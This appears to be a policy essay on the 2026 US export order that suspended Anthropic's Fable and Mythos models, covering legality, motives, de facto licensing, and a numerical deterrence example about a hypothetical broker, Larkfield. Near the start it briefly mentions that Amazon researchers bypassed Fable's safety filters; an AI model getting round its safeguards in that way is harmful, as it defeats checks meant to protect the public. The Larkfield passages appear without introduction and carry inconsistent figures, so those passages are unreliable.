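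Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had mentioned the problem by chance on a White House call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with the talks who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

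On June 12 officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model. Amodei replied that the bypass was too narrow to be dangerous. In a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had turned off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

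The Commerce Department restored access in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let about 100 approved organizations use Mythos again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

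By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a license to export something. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. They take effect at once and require no public comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau (BIS), told a House committee in July that other departments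 had not reviewed Lutnick's letter and did not have to.

The letter cited authority under a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and under a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Under a separate "deemed exports" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

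It is doubtful whether these powers cover the use of a model over the internet. Somebody who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never receives the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies three times, most recently in 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. The order also applied to every foreign national, though the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries.

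Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access counts as an export because a foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable's answers and so acquire some of its abilities. But the rule on deemed exports exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it. It would be odd to treat access to a model more strictly for the same reason.

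Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and thought the legal framework at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. That argument would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Fable's filters did not work. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

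Anthropic's own objections were mostly about the facts and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later reported that eight other models, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It argued that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments." Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear rules.

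### Security or revenge?

The administration argued that it could not leave a powerful hacking tool on the market while Anthropic debated how serious the problem was. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. Anthropic itself had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release.

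Officials had also begun to distrust the company before June. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos and then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China.

If the bypass had exposed everything Mythos could do, waiting even a week for a hearing might have been a serious mistake. The public evidence suggests it exposed much less. According to Anthropic, testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own.

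Critics suspected revenge, because in February Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk," which it had never done to an American business. In March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked these measures as probable "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (quoted in AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*). *US judge's forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word* (Whitford, 2026) reports that in August Lin ruled it "undisputed" that the label was unlawful retaliation, though the government could still appeal.

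Those rulings do not cover the export order. Sacks wrote that anyone who connected it to the earlier disputes was wrong, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not directly accuse the administration of retaliation this time. The government also lifted the order while its dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon continued, and within two weeks of imposing the order, it had asked a competitor to limit a release too. So retaliation seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and the government's secret letter gave no reasons that could settle the question.

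### A license in all but name

The competitor, OpenAI, released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only about 20 companies, each approved by the government. OpenAI had planned a broad launch and had been showing the model to officials for a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI cooperated but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had permitted the broad launch.

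In August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and told the companies it briefed that it would not publish the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) lists what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and which partners would get early access. American open-weight models were reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported concern that companies that had not been briefed might not take part because they knew too little about the framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unclear.

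The administration has also kept asking for voluntary promises. At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (all six are named in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Londono welcomed the commitment as a step toward self-regulation but thought it left important questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

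The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The government sets the standard, chooses the early customers and decides when the public gets the model. Kessler gave this view some support in July by telling the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

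For Anthropic, the June order was a license requirement, because giving a foreigner access without permission would have been unlawful. The term fits other developers less well, because no general law forbids them to release a model without approval. A developer that ignored a government request would break no rule, but it would risk getting a letter like Anthropic's. That risk may be enough to make developers comply. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House."

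The Center for American Progress also calls the export order a stark contradiction of the executive order. It was a political contradiction but probably not a legal one, because the executive order's disclaimer about licensing applies only to the section on the voluntary framework, and another section preserves any powers agencies already had under other laws. The disclaimer therefore did not rule out the government blocking a model.

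An unofficial license can impose the same delays as an official one, but it lacks the protections of a licensing law, which would normally state the standard a company has to meet and how it can appeal. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

It also gives officials room for favoritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Officials could also give one party's campaign committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other party's. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the public might not find out under a secret framework.

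### What other companies learned

The June order appears to have had a strong effect on other companies. OpenAI was already showing GPT-5.6 to officials before June 12, so the order did not start its cooperation. But it accepted a list of about 20 customers two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and by then the threat of an order had probably become more believable.

It is less clear what conduct the threat discourages. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the government for weeks and had warned at launch that people would find narrow ways around them. The government apparently penalized the company for refusing to withdraw the model when officials asked. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, "this would have never happened." Companies could reasonably conclude that they should do whatever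 officials ask.

This may sometimes make companies safer, since officials who worry about cyberattacks will favor developers who also take them seriously. But a company could also win favor by praising the president, hiring well-connected lobbyists or dropping a lawsuit.

Suppose Larkfield has a 30 percent chance each year of losing its permit if officials dislike it and a 5 percent chance if they like it, whether or not it cheats truckers. If officials like it and it earns its original profit of $10 million a year from the permit, its franchise value would be about $62 million. Staying on good terms with officials would be worth more than $15 million to Larkfield this year, but paying its truckers would do nothing to protect the permit.

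### When a firm is too useful to close

The government could act quickly in June partly because most customers could go back to Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, or use one from OpenAI. But the order also hurt people the government wanted to help. The NSA lost access to Mythos. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that the shutdown harmed cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Rozenshtein predicted in the first days that the government would want to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

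The first customers to get Mythos back included American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. This is weak evidence that officials make exceptions first where dependence is greatest. A regulator could make such exceptions for a model that many firms rent, but if it revoked a license covering a whole firm, it would find it harder to exempt only some of that firm's customers.

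Suppose Larkfield doubles in size, so that its franchise value rises from $90 million to $180 million. If cheating still carried a 30 percent chance of losing the permit, the threat would deter cheating that gains the firm up to $54 million, instead of $27 million.

But suppose Larkfield now arranges most deliveries to a region's supermarkets and hospitals, and officials fear empty shelves. The chance that they revoke the permit after detecting fraud falls from 60 percent to 15 percent. Since FMCSA detects half of such frauds, the overall chance of revocation is then 7.5 percent. Although Larkfield now has $180 million to lose, twice as much as before, the largest gain the threat can deter is half what it was, at 0.075 × $180 million = $13.5 million.

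Meanwhile, Larkfield could steal more. The smaller Larkfield might have taken about $9 million by booking every load it could find and paying for none of them, and the threat would have deterred that. A firm twice the size might take about $19 million, too much for the threat to deter.

The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Before a fraud, officials want the firm to believe they would close it. Afterward, closing the firm won't bring back the money and will hurt its customers, so a lighter penalty looks more sensible in each case. A firm that foresees this has little reason to fear closure. It may even try to become indispensable, for instance by delivering to hospitals at a loss to protect its permit.

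Auditing offers a precedent. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms remained. In 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade taxes. Prosecutors let it pay $456 million and accept outside monitoring instead of putting it on trial, and many observers thought they feared reducing the four firms to three.

An AI-run firm might take less time than an ordinary one to become so important that a government would hesitate to revoke its license. It could grow quickly without hiring anyone, and its customers would have no experienced staff to turn to if the AI stopped. This is speculation, since no AI-run firm is yet important enough to test it.

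### Making the threat believable

Officials are more likely to use a penalty that does less damage. In June they began with an order that shut both models down for everyone, then relaxed it in stages. A graduated system would instead start with a deadline to fix the problem and escalate to a ban on taking new customers, then suspension, and finally revocation.

For the larger Larkfield, a six-month suspension would cost about $10 million. If officials still revoked the permit in 15 percent of detected cases but imposed this suspension in another 45 percent, the largest gain deterred would rise from $13.5 million to about $15.8 million. But officials might also start to suspend firms they would otherwise have closed. If revocations fell to 12 percent of detected cases and suspensions rose to 48 percent, that figure would drop to $13.2 million, slightly lower than with no suspensions. Graduated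 penalties therefore help only if officials still revoke permits often enough.

Fixed triggers leave officials less choice. Congress set one for banks in 1991, after regulators had let insolvent thrifts stay open in the 1980s. Once a bank's tangible capital falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators must generally take it over within 90 days. A trucking law could require FMCSA to revoke a broker's permit if the broker left more than $500,000 of undisputed bills unpaid for 60 days. If the rule brought the chance of revocation after detection back to 60 percent, the threat would again deter the larger Larkfield from violations that would gain it up to $54 million.

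A firm can stay just below a fixed trigger, however, and officials may look for exceptions when a large firm crosses it. It is also much harder to write a trigger for a dangerous model than for an unpaid bill. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass of a model's safeguards on four points:

- How far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do.
- How many different kinds of attack it makes possible.
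- How little work it takes to turn it into a real attack.
- How easily other people could find it.

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, mainly to help developers decide how fast to respond. A government could also use it to decide when to halt a model. It might have helped in June, because Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same things would have produced a low score on the first point. But officials disputed how dangerous the bypass was, so someone other than the developer would have to assign the score. The trigger would also have to be public, because a developer cannot deliberately stay within a limit that only the NSA and a few companies know.

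If licenses had short terms, each one would expire unless officials renewed it, so they would not have to build a case for revoking it. This might work well for a small broker, but refusing to renew a large broker's license would cause the same shortages as revoking it, so renewal would probably become automatic.

Frequent renewals would also cause more mistaken refusals, which weaken the deterrent, and would give officials more chances to ask for favors. Short terms make more sense for the government's restrictions than for the license. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice," whereas the Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary.

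An independent hearing would address the two main complaints about the June order, which were weak evidence and political motives. Experts could have tested within days whether other models could do what Fable had done, which was the central dispute. In an emergency, the hearing could follow the halt. The Center for American Progress proposes requiring the government to disclose any restriction and let the company challenge it in court, and suggests that Congress might be able to overrule the restriction. Involving Congress could make the decision political again, because members who represent a large employer would have a strong incentive to protect it.

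Hearings would also strengthen deterrence if they reduced the number of honest firms that lose their licenses. But they would not make anyone more willing to close a firm that hospitals depend on, because a judge can worry about shortages as much as an official can.

A takeover plan addresses that worry. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, regulators closed it on a Friday and had it running under new management on Monday, without rescuing its shareholders. The government could require Larkfield to name a standby broker, give the standby access to an up-to-date copy of its contracts and bookings, and hold shippers' payments in a separate account. If FMCSA revoked Larkfield's permit, the standby would finish the deliveries and pay the truckers.

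If the plan cost the larger Larkfield $1 million a year, its franchise value would fall by $9 million, to $171 million. If officials were then willing to revoke the permit in 60 percent of the cases they detected, the threat would deter violations worth up to about $51 million to the firm, nearly four times as much as without the plan. But this works only if the owner loses the business. If the owner could sell Larkfield's customer list to the standby for its full value, revocation would cost the owner very little, so the proceeds of any sale should go first to the unpaid truckers and then to the government.

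An AI-run firm would be easier to take over than a bank in one respect, because a trustee could keep the same software running under new instructions. That would be unwise if the software had committed the fraud. A standby broker that rented the same model might have the same fault, or lose its own AI manager in the same shutdown, so the plan would need a broker that could run on a different model.
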